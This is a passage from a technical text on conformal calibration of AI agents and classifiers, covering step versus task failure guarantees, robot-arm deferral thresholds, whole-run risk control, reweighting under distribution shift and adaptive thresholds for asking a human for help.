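When a collection of groups is too complex for an exact guarantee, Gibbs and colleagues estimate the coverage each group actually gets, and in a simulated example the estimates matched the measured rates. Someone who knows which failures would matter has to list the groups. An unlisted kind of failure gets only the average guarantee, and listing it doesn't help much if the calibration set contains no example of it. The flight software section covers this problem.

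## A robot arm calibrated on whole tasks: step errors and task failures

An agent that meets a strict error limit at each step can still fail most of its long tasks. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of its steps and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 100 steps of a task are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of its 100-step tasks contain at least one mistake.

A per-decision guarantee limits the error rate over steps, while an episode guarantee limits the share of whole tasks that fail. The union bound is the simplest way to get an episode guarantee from a per-decision one, because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. To hold failures of a 100-step task to 5%, a designer limits the chance of error at each step to 0.05%.

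This works however the steps depend on each other, but a 0.05% budget needs at least 1,999 labelled steps under the conformal risk control formula, and the strict threshold makes the agent ask often. A 5% budget on whole tasks needs only 19 labelled tasks, although each one is a complete run.

### Errors that cluster and errors that the agent repairs

The 63% task failure rate depends on step errors being independent. If each task is either right at every step or wrong at every step, only 1% of tasks fail. If no task contains more than one error, every 100-step task must contain exactly one, so all tasks fail. A 1% error rate per step is therefore compatible with any task failure rate from 1% to 100%.

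Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that good confidence estimates for steps can combine into a bad estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent's task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent reports 50% confidence in each, so its step estimates are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the task succeeds half the time when both steps need heads, and never when the first needs heads and the second needs tails.

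Lin and colleagues also measured how step errors depend on each other. In chains of linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. The correlation was clearer in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts and sees the results. Errors there clustered in the same runs. As a result, multiplying the step success rates, which assumes independent errors, underestimated the chance of an error-free run beyond the first few steps for both models tested. They also derive a limit on how wrong the multiplication can be, but in a typical 20-step case the limit is uninformative once the correlation reaches about 0.13.

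Whether clustering helps depends on what counts as failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and a correlation of about 0.3. At least one step fails in 8.3% of runs, compared with 9.75% if the steps were independent, but both fail in 1.67% of runs rather than 0.25%. The correlation therefore helps when a task needs both steps to succeed, and hurts when the second step is there to catch the first one's mistakes.

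All these calculations assume that one failed step ruins the task. Many agents can retry a failed call or change their plan. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, the 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and 100 independent steps fail 9.5% of the time instead of 63%. A step can also succeed and still ruin the task, as when an arm picks up a cup in a grip that makes it impossible to hang the cup on its hook. Labeling a step as right only if the task can still succeed afterwards would make the multiplication valid again, but Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can observe that label while the task is running.

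### Running every task at every threshold

The alternative is to count failed tasks directly. KnowNo came closer to this by calibrating on each task's weakest step, but it used recordings in which every action was correct. Liu and colleagues rerun the whole task for every threshold they consider. Their system, R2-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" into movements. To help with unfamiliar tasks, the system finds similar moments in a memory of expert demonstrations and shows them to the model.

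The model sometimes misuses this help. In one run, it received demonstrations of the right task and still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small network that estimates how far the model's next movement is from the one an expert would make. They train it partly on deliberately misleading demonstrations so that it learns to detect when demonstrations mislead the model. The arm moves on its own if the estimate is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, an expert supplies the movement.

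The calibration has five steps:

1. Choose K candidate thresholds and N calibration tasks in advance.
2. For each candidate, reset the simulator to the start of every task and run it to the end, with the expert helping whenever the arm asks. Count the failures, F.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly the limit ε. F then follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability ε.
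4. Certify the candidate if this chance is at most δ/K.
5. Among the certified candidates, use the one that asked least often.

A threshold whose true failure rate exceeds ε passes its test with probability at most δ/K. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the K candidates that passes has a true failure rate of at most ε, and the user can choose among them by any criterion. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues call this general approach Learn then Test. It avoids the flaw in the image classifier's halving search, where error counts on the calibration cases determined which thresholds were tested.

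Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20%, δ is 10%, and there are 20 candidates and 200 tasks, so each test has a level of 0.5%. A candidate with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 40 tasks on average. It would have a 0.36% chance of failing 25 or fewer and a 0.64% chance of failing 26 or fewer, so a candidate passes only if it fails at most 25 tasks, or 12.5%. If there were only one candidate, it could pass with up to 32 failures.

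### When asking more makes things worse

Raising the threshold does not always reduce questions and add failures, because each decision in a multi-step task changes what the arm meets next. With a high threshold, the arm may act alone at a doubtful moment, knock the bowl over and then need help for the rest of the task, whereas with a lower one it might have asked once and finished alone. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the ask rate separately at every candidate threshold.

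The failure rate need not be monotone either. An expert may grip the bowl by its far rim and then hand back control to a model that has learned to carry bowls only by the near rim. A stricter threshold would then cause a failure that the arm could have avoided on its own. In one group of tasks, the arm succeeded 70.8% of the time when the expert was called in at a randomly chosen 43% of steps, and 72.0% of the time without help, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

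This rules out conformal risk control, which needs a monotone loss, but not the binomial test, which evaluates each candidate threshold on its own runs. Running every task at every threshold takes computing time, or real time if there is no simulator. Liu and colleagues used ten candidates and 200 tasks, so each calibration took 2,000 complete runs. An agent that makes real payments can't repeat the same month ten times to compare thresholds.

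### What R2-VLA achieved

The experiments tested the system with three underlying models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups. Three groups test new arrangements, objects and goals, and the fourth has longer tasks. The target success rate was generally at least five percentage points above what the model achieved alone.

| Model | Target success (three groups / long tasks) | Average success alone | Average success with asking | Steps referred to the expert |
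|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 65% / 35% | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 75% / 40% | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 80% / 40% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The system met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group. In the other, π0-FAST succeeded in 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%, a shortfall that chance could explain. Using the uncertainty score to decide when the expert took over helped, since handing over the same share of π0-FAST's steps at random moments raised average success only to 65.5%. With a score based on the model's own spread of possible actions, the expert had to take over 59.1% of steps for success to reach 70.2%.

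Still, π0-FAST referred about half its steps for a gain of nine percentage points. The targets correspond to failure limits of 20% to 65%, far higher than most people would accept from a kitchen robot. Even an arm with a 1% limit would fail regularly over thousands of tasks. The section on an agent with a mentor covers limits over a whole lifetime.

The expert is another trained policy, not a person. Asking it at every step would still leave its own failures, so no threshold can reliably bring the failure rate below the expert's. On the long tasks, the expert made two-thirds of π0-FAST's moves, and the arm still failed 57% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained the expert on all the demonstrations, including those they had set aside for calibration and testing, so it may be less helpful on tasks it has never seen.

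The results don't fit the calibration procedure very well. In the next table, the second column comes from the binomial test at the 0.5% level, the same level Liu and colleagues used (δ of 5% divided among ten candidates). The last two columns average π0-FAST's results over the three groups with a 20% failure limit.

| Calibration tasks | Most failures that pass | Failures in testing | Steps referred |
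|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 (4%) | 17.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 9 (9%) | 18.0% | 49.0% |
| 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 18.3% | 43.2% |
| 400 | 59 (14.8%) | 17.7% | 40.3% |

The number of referred steps falls as the calibration set grows, as expected when the test becomes less strict. The failure rate should also rise towards the limit, but it hardly moves. With 50 calibration tasks, a threshold with a true failure rate of 16% would have less than a 1% chance of passing. The paper doesn't explain how such thresholds passed in all three groups. Perhaps the calibration tasks were easier than the test tasks, or the experiments used a looser rule than the published one. The measured success rates show that asking helped this arm, but they are weak evidence that the certificate works as described.

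Each question also gives the system a new expert movement, which it can add to its memory. Over several rounds, success rose and the arm asked less often. But a larger memory changes which demonstrations the model receives, and so changes its actions and uncertainty scores, even though the model stays the same. The guarantee then no longer covers the old threshold. Liu and colleagues repeat the whole calibration on fresh starting positions after each update and divide δ among the rounds. With five rounds, ten candidate thresholds and a total δ of 5%, each test has a level of 0.1%, and a threshold passes at the 20% limit only if the arm fails at most 22 of 200 tasks.

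### Searching many settings with Pareto testing

Dividing δ among the candidates makes each test stricter when a designer varies more than the threshold. Four models, five memory sizes and 20 thresholds make 400 combinations. With δ at 10%, each test has a level of 0.025%, and a combination passes only if it fails at most 21 of 200 tasks.

The designer can avoid the division by testing the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full level δ, and stopping at the first that fails. An unsafe candidate can get a certificate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, because otherwise testing stops there. The first unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, however many candidates follow. In the example with 20 thresholds, the designer could start with the strictest and allow 32 failures in 200 instead of 25.

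The order has to be fixed before the designer sees the test results, and it should run from safest to riskiest, since one early failure ends the search. A single threshold usually has a natural order. Combinations of model, memory size and threshold don't, and Pareto testing uses part of the data to find one:

1. Split the calibration tasks in two. Run every combination on the first part and estimate its failure rate and ask rate.
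2. Drop every combination that another dominates on these two measures. Sort the remaining ones, the Pareto front, from the lowest failure rate to the highest.
3. Run these on the second part in that order, test each at the full level δ, and stop at the first that fails.
4. Use the certified combination that asks least.

As with the phone agent's harm budget, the split lets the designer search freely on the first part. With 100 tasks in each part, a combination passes with up to 14 failures in 100, or 14%. The limit is 10.5% when the designer instead divides δ among 400 combinations and uses all 200 tasks. The designer needs to rerun only the combinations on the front, which avoids running more complete tasks for the others.

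The method can also enforce several limits at once, for example on failed tasks and on collisions. A combination must pass a separate test for each one. The main weakness is that the method depends on the order of testing. If the estimates from the first part are noisy, a bad combination may come early and end the search before the good ones are tested.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

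In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) calibrate on whole runs of an agent that looks up documents, calls tools and writes an answer. In the basic version, the system decides whether to release the answer or intervene after the run ends. Because the decision can't affect the run, the same recorded runs can be used for every threshold, and loosening the threshold never reduces the number of faulty runs let through.

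The system gives each step j a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, based for example on how well a document supports the question or whether a tool reported an error. It combines them into a score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2) … (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 combine to a run score of 0.35. Thirty steps with a score of 0.02 each combine to 0.45, so a long run of nearly harmless steps can score higher than a short one with a real problem. Conformal risk control then sets the threshold using each run as one case, which limits the acted-and-wrong rate over runs. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

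The guarantee applies to the released answer, so it suits an agent that only reads and writes text. If the agent sent an email at step three, rejecting the run afterwards doesn't unsend it.

A check on the final answer alone controls the release of runs with visibly wrong answers, but not of runs where an earlier step failed and the answer isn't visibly wrong. In one experiment, a scripted agent retrieved passages from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about texts, and sometimes called a counting tool. Halfway through, Opoku and Banahene made retrieval and the tool tasks harder. The limit was 8%.

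| Calibrated on | Released and faulty, after the change | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% | not given |
| Whole run, adjusted for drift | 5.5% | 86.4% |

Calibrating on whole runs did not keep risk within the limit once conditions changed. The adjusted version met the limit, but mainly by stopping most runs. It released 13.6% of them, and about two in five of the released runs were faulty if the risk figure is a share of all runs, as the paper's definition implies. The test was severe, since retrieval failed in 91% of runs, and it did not involve a language model.

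The adjustment for drift gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. This reduces the effective sample size, n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each run. With equal weights, n_eff is the number of runs. To allow for chance, the method subtracts √(log(m/δ) / 2n_eff) from the risk budget, where m is the number of candidate thresholds. The guarantee still has an extra error term, which is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and current runs multiplied by a constant for how quickly risk changes with distance.

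In the SQuAD experiment, the effective sample size was about 321. With δ at 5% and only four candidate thresholds, the subtraction would be 8.3 percentage points, more than the 8% budget. The theorem therefore can't certify any threshold there, and the 5.5% is only a measurement. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene estimated the two error terms together and got a median of 67.5 percentage points after the change. They treat this as a warning that the calibration data no longer support the threshold, which seems right.

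ToolChain-CRC can also raise an alarm during a run. After each step, it multiplies a running product by a factor that is above 1 if the observed risk is well above the budget and below 1 otherwise. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 1/δ. If the risk is acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most δ, however often the system checks. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound before a failure. The system has to estimate the risk of each step before anyone has audited it.

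The quality of any such rule depends on the score. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that one bad episode can derail a conversation in which most steps look fine, so its score combines the average risk of the worst steps with the risk of the single worst step. If 39 steps have a risk of 0.1 and one has 0.9, the plain average is 0.12, but the TRACER score is 0.6 when the worst step and the average of the worst tenth of steps get equal weight. The score also uses signs other than the model's confidence, such as repeated messages or tool results that don't match the request. TRACER doesn't set a threshold with a risk guarantee, but a calibration method like the one above could use its score.

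### Certifying a chain of separately calibrated parts

Sometimes nobody can recalibrate the whole system because its parts come from different suppliers. Li studies a security agent with two stages. The first classifies network traffic, and if it finds an attack, the second identifies the variant. Each stage produces a conformal prediction set, and the run fails if either set misses the right answer. If each stage is allowed a 5% error rate, the union bound guarantees that at most 10% of runs fail on average.

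For two stages, the exact failure rate is the sum of the two rates minus the rate at which both fail. An auditor with labelled runs can estimate this overlap and certify a failure rate lower than the sum. In the earlier example, where both stages fail in 1.67% of runs, about 180 audited runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. A standard binomial test would need more than 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of showing that the true failure rate, 8.3%, is below 10%.

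With three stages, subtracting every pairwise overlap can give the wrong answer. Suppose three stages always fail together, in 5% of runs. Their failure rates sum to 15%, and subtracting the three overlaps of 5% gives 0%, although the true rate is 5%. Subtracting only two of the overlaps gives a valid upper limit, here exactly 5%. Even exact failure rates for every stage and pair don't determine the overall failure rate. Li constructs two systems in which each stage fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet one system fails in 73% of runs and the other in 96%.

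When an auditor can see whole runs, it is simpler to count the failures and put a binomial limit on that number. Li compared both approaches on two datasets with six open language models. The direct count gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the audit was large enough, but a looser limit when the audit was too small. The calculation from separate stages and their overlap was tighter by only 0.6% on average.

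In Li's original design, the second stage's label was just another name for the first stage's category, so the two stages failed together almost by definition. This inflated the correlation between their failures to nearly 1. When the second stage had a different task, the average correlation was 0.30. The dependence was about the same when the two stages used different models, which suggests that some traffic is hard for every model to classify.

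At the 10% budget, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of runs on average. Li then applied the first-stage classifiers to traffic from the other dataset without recalibrating them. Their prediction sets never contained the right answer, even where the model's top choice was right in 78% of cases. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without labels.

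## Classifiers and forecasters on changing data: reweighted and continually adjusted thresholds

When Li applied calibrated classifiers to traffic from another dataset, their prediction sets never contained the right answer, because the new cases were not exchangeable with the calibration cases. A designer can correct the threshold for a single, known change in the mix of cases by weighting the calibration cases unequally. If the data keep changing in unknown ways, the designer has to keep adjusting the threshold in response to observed errors.

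### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose an office calibrates an invoice-reading program when two-thirds of its invoices are typed and one-third are scanned. A new supplier then reverses the proportions. Scanned invoices are harder for the program to read, so the old cut-off now keeps too few answers and excludes the right one too often. The calibration set contains scanned invoices, but too few for the new mix.

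Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the mix by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (probability of input x now) / (probability of input x during calibration).

This is the likelihood ratio, which here is 2 for scanned invoices and 0.5 for typed ones. The table lists nine invented calibration invoices, sorted by the nonconformity score of the right answer.

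| Score | Kind | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | typed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | typed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | typed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | typed | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | scanned | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.30 | typed | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.45 | typed | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | scanned | 2 | 7.0 |
| 0.70 | scanned | 2 | 9.0 |

With an 80% target, the ordinary formula takes the 8th smallest score, 0.50. The weighted version takes the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 80% of the total weight, including the new invoice's own weight. For a new scanned invoice the total is 9 + 2 = 11, and 80% of that is 8.8, which the running total first reaches at a score of 0.70. The program therefore keeps more candidate answers and asks more often. With a 90% target it would need a running total of 9.9, but the nine invoices' weights add up to only 9, so it keeps every answer.

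The proof differs from the ordinary one in one step. Suppose someone sees all ten invoices but doesn't know which is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the probability that invoice i is new is proportional to w(x_i), because putting it last multiplies the likelihood of the whole arrangement by that ratio. The outcome probabilities cancel in the ratio, provided that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. The new score is then at or below the weighted quantile with at least the promised probability.

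By the effective sample size formula from the robot arm section, these nine weighted invoices carry about as much information as six unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. A simple model predicted a range meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. They shifted the test data by sampling it so that low frequencies and large values of one airflow measurement became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, the ranges from ordinary conformal prediction contained 90.2% of the true values on the original mix and 82.2% on the shifted one. Weighting raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%, though individual splits varied more, which they attribute to the smaller effective sample.

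### What the weights require

The airfoil result is a best case because the researchers built the shift and knew every weight exactly. In practice, practitioners have to estimate the weights, usually from many unlabelled recent inputs. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from calibration inputs. If p is the classifier's estimated probability that an input is recent, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), and the constant factor can be ignored because it cancels in the quantile.

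Reweighting becomes difficult with rich inputs such as photographs or long documents. A good classifier may tell old data from new almost perfectly, and then a few calibration cases get nearly all the weight and the effective sample size falls to almost nothing.

Weighting also corrects only for changes in the mix of inputs. If the office changes its rules about which account an invoice belongs to, the old labels are wrong under the new rules, and weighting can't correct them. A related method handles changes in how common each outcome is, provided that cases with the same outcome still look the same, as when fraud becomes more common but fraudulent invoices don't change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this method to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

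Reweighting also does not help with new kinds of input. If the first handwritten invoice arrives in July, the calibration set contains no similar cases whose weight could be increased.

A less obvious condition is that the new mix must also not depend on the calibration data. This condition fails if an office looks at the calibration results and then sends the agent more of the work it did well on. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this feedback covariate shift from ordinary covariate shift, in which the test distribution is fixed in advance.

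### Clipped weights on a phone

CORA, the phone agent with a harm budget, has a weighted version of its threshold rule for users whose mix of apps differs from the calibration data. Feng and colleagues estimate how common each app is from an unlabelled window of recent use and divide by its share of the calibration set. They then clip the result, so that no weight is below a fixed minimum or above a fixed maximum, w_max. The system uses the largest threshold for which

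(Σ w_i L_i + w_max) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α,

where L_i is 1 if calibration action i is harmful and the system would have executed it. The w_max terms allow for the next action, whose weight could be that large.

Clipping stops a handful of actions in a rare app from determining the threshold, but it also weakens the correction. In an invented example, banking apps make up 200 of 10,000 calibration actions (2%) but 20% of actions in use. The budget is 1%, and all the harm happens in banking apps.

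| | Exact weights | Weights clipped at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a banking action | 10 | 4 |
| Banking share of the total weight | 20% | 9% |
| Harmful banking actions the threshold may let through | 9 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
| Harm rate in use | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Effective sample size | about 3,800 | about 8,000 |

Clipping the weights doubles both the effective sample and the permitted harm. Underestimating how often people use their banking apps would have the same effect. Clipping gives the maximum weight to an app that is missing from the calibration set, but the set has no actions from that app to weight.

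The weights also assume that actions within an app stay the same, but an app update could change them. Feng and colleagues call the weighted rule a robustness extension and don't claim that it restores the exact guarantee unless its assumptions hold.

### How much set coverage a shift can cost

It is also possible to bound the damage without estimating the shift. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and three co-authors use weights between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance, for example lower weights for older cases. They prove that

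set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i, with w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data sequence and its distribution after case i and the new case are swapped. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. When the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so every d_i is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

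An office that changed its accounting software might have 900 labelled invoices from before the change and 100 from after it. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.2 and all invoices get equal weight, the loss could be as large as 0.4 × 900/1,001, or 36 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only 54%. Giving each old invoice a weight of 0.01 limits the loss to 3.3 points, but it also reduces the effective sample to about 119 invoices, only slightly more than the 100 new ones.

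These are worst cases, and the real loss may be much smaller. The office also can't calculate its own guarantee, because it doesn't know the distance. The bound is more useful for choosing weights, because it shows that a case from a very different period can do harm only in proportion to its weight.

### Photographs replaced by sketches

A correction can restore average coverage and still leave coverage poor for some kinds of case. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three models that match images to text and can sort images into any list of categories a user types in, without training on that list. They calibrated each model on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 90% target and then, without recalibrating, measured set coverage on other image collections.

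| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs selected to fool classifiers | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

On sketches, the prediction sets contained the right answer about 86% of the time, against a target of 90%, but the shortfall was much larger in some categories. The study measured each of the 1,000 categories separately, with 50 sketches in each. With a valid method, almost no category would fall below 70% by chance. For all three models, 10–12% of categories were below 70%, and in the worst category the set never contained the right answer.

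The researchers then applied their own version of Conf-OT, a published repair that uses the unlabelled test images to realign the models' scores with the mix of categories in the calibration data. This raised average set coverage on the sketches to 89–90% for all three models. For CLIP, it also reduced the average shortfall per category from 6.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Coverage for the worst category stayed at 0%.

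The average holds up because of the images the models recognise. The set included the right category 97–99% of the time when a model's top guess was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. If a model nearly always guesses wrong on a category, the sets for that category will therefore often omit the right answer, but this barely affects the average over all 1,000 categories.

Per-class calibration, which worked for the truck component failures, did not carry over from photographs to sketches. The thresholds each category needed on sketches had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those learned on photographs. Accuracy on photographs also did not predict which categories would fail. For CLIP, accuracy on photographs had a correlation of 0.14 with set coverage on sketches, compared with 0.70 for accuracy on sketches. An operator would therefore need labelled sketches to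 find the categories with low coverage. Recalibrating with labelled sketches of every category raised the worst category's coverage to 75%.

A stricter overall target was not an adequate substitute. With a 99.9% target, coverage for CLIP's worst category was only 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 categories. As Sharma and Dutta acknowledge, part of the problem is probably the models rather than the calibration, since no cut-off can fix a model that ranks the right answer far down its list.

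### A level that moves after every error

Weights need some idea of how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without one. Their method applies to a stream of cases in which the right answer appears after each prediction. It keeps a working level, α_t, which starts at the target α, and builds each prediction set as if α_t were the target. After each case it updates the level:

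α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level, so the next sets are larger. A hit raises it slightly. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.00495 and a hit raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 hits to cancel one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about the data:

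1. If the level falls below 0, the method keeps every possible answer. It can't miss, so the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, the method always misses, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ Σ(α − err_t).
3. Rearranging, the average error rate minus α equals (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).
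4. The numerator is bounded by step 1, so the difference is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT) in either direction.

For a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, this bound is 199/T, so the average error rate is within about 20 percentage points of the target after 1,000 decisions, 2 points after 10,000 and 0.2 points after 100,000.

That seems very loose for a thousand decisions, but mostly in the harmless direction, where the program makes fewer errors than the target allows. The level starts at 0.01 and can't fall below −0.005, so by step 3, the program can exceed the target by at most 0.015/0.005, or three errors, for a total of at most 13 in its first 1,000 decisions.

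The problem arises later in a run, because each hit raises the level a little and these increases add up over many easy cases. After 10,000 decisions without an error, the level would be 0.51. If the cases then suddenly became hard, the program could make about 100 errors in a row before it went back to keeping every answer, and the average error rate over the whole run would still be about 1%. The 20-point figure therefore fairly describes what can happen in 1,000 decisions in the middle of a run.

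Capping the level at its starting value avoids this. The same proof then limits the excess to three errors in any stretch of decisions. However, the program keeps asking through the easy period, when the target would have allowed it to act more often.

Even then, the guarantee applies to the average error rate over time. A program that kept every possible answer for 99 cases and none for the hundredth would also have a 1% error rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, though it is available under arbitrary and unknown shifts, where methods that assume a limited departure from exchangeability no longer apply.

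A larger step size makes the level adapt faster but also swing, so the sets alternate between too large and too small. A very small step size behaves almost like a fixed threshold. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels and still followed the shifts in their data.

### Share prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's relative price change. A standard financial model, refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days, predicted the next day's value. The conformal method put a range around that prediction, with a target of containing the actual value on 90% of days. They measured how often it did so over windows of 500 days.

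With a fixed level, the coverage of the prediction sets sometimes moved far from 90%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, coverage fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed within the variation expected from independent errors at a 10% rate. The paper shows results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but reports that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

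The other test used county vote totals from the 2020 American presidential election. The counties came in order of time zone, from east to west, to imitate how results arrive on election night. The fixed method's set coverage dropped when the results moved from one time zone to the next, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

Both tests suit the method because the true value always arrives soon after the prediction, whatever the program predicted, and missed predictions cause no harm that the tests need to measure.

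### From prediction sets to decisions

An agent that acts doesn't need a prediction set for its threshold to adapt. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2024), Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues apply the same kind of update directly to a setting that makes decisions bolder or more cautious, such as how close a robot may pass to a pedestrian. After each decision they compare the loss with the budget:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − loss_t),

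where a higher λ means bolder decisions and η is the step size. The proof is also similar. It needs one condition in place of "keep every answer", namely some setting cautious enough that the loss returns to within the budget if the system stays there for a limited number of steps. Their experiments cover robots moving among people, share trading and manufacturing.

For a deference threshold, the loss is 1 when the agent acts and is wrong, so the update controls how often this happens. The cautious setting is to ask every time. Like CORA's guarantee, this assumes that asking never leads to an error.

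As a side effect of the update, the threshold rises whenever the agent asks, because the loss is then 0. An agent that has just become cautious therefore gets bolder with every question, even if the answers show that it would have been wrong each time.

### Errors that nobody reports

The update also depends on someone noticing the errors. A forecaster learns the share price the next day, but an office may never learn that its agent filed a letter in the wrong folder. If the update counts unreported errors as successes, it brings the rate of *reported* errors to the target. With a 1% target and one error in ten reported, the true rate can settle at 10%.

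Asking gives better information because a person then looks at the case. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this. It defines a missed-support error as a case in which the agent acted alone although help would have materially improved the result. The missed-support rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of cases where help would have mattered. The method is designed to make the agent ask as rarely as possible while keeping this rate within a target.

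The best rule provably puts a threshold on the probability that help would improve the result, rather than on the agent's own uncertainty. An agent may be very unsure about a case that the person couldn't solve either, and then asking gains nothing.

Whether help would have mattered is visible only when the agent asks. If it asked only above its threshold, it would never find the cases below it that needed help. The method therefore asks at random in a share μ of the cases below the threshold. It moves the threshold only when the agent asked and help did improve the result:

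- If the score was at or above the threshold, the threshold rises by ηα.
- If the score was below the threshold and the question was a random one, the threshold falls by η(1 − μ − α)/μ.

With a 20% target, a step size of 0.01 and random questions on 10% of the cases below the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.002 or falls by 0.07 at a time. The fall is larger because each case found at random represents about ten, nine of which nobody checked.

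The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the random questions, for any sequence of cases. The missed-support rate exceeds the target by at most

(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 log(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 log(4/δ)/(3μN),

where N is the number of cases in which help would have mattered. With μ at 10%, δ at 5% and a step size of 0.05, which are settings of the size they used, this is 69 percentage points for 1,000 such cases, 20 points for 10,000 and 6 points for 100,000. If help matters in one case in five, 10,000 such cases take 50,000 decisions.

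### Agents that ask at the wrong times

Kiyani and colleagues compared their method with agents that decide for themselves when to ask. They used three language models and four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics. The table gives some results for these agents.

| Model and task | Cases where help would have mattered | Cases where the agent asked | Missed-support rate |
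|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, questions about tables | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% |

Gemini requested help on about two-thirds of the mathematics problems. Help would have changed the result on one in 24, and Gemini failed to request it on one in seven of those. Qwen requested help on nearly a quarter of the diagnoses but missed most of those where help would have changed the result.

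The researchers set their method's target to the rate at which each agent missed support on its own, so that they could compare how many questions the method and the agent asked. Measured rates came close to the target on all twelve combinations of model and task, much faster than the bound suggests. When the score came from a small model trained during the run on a numerical summary of each prompt, the method asked less often than the agent alone on all twelve. When the score was the agent's stated confidence, the results were unreliable, and the method sometimes asked far more often than the agent alone.

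The comparison is fair, but the target miss rates are high, ranging from 11% to 71%. Controlling the rate at 71% doesn't make an agent safe, because it can still miss 71% of the cases where it needed help.

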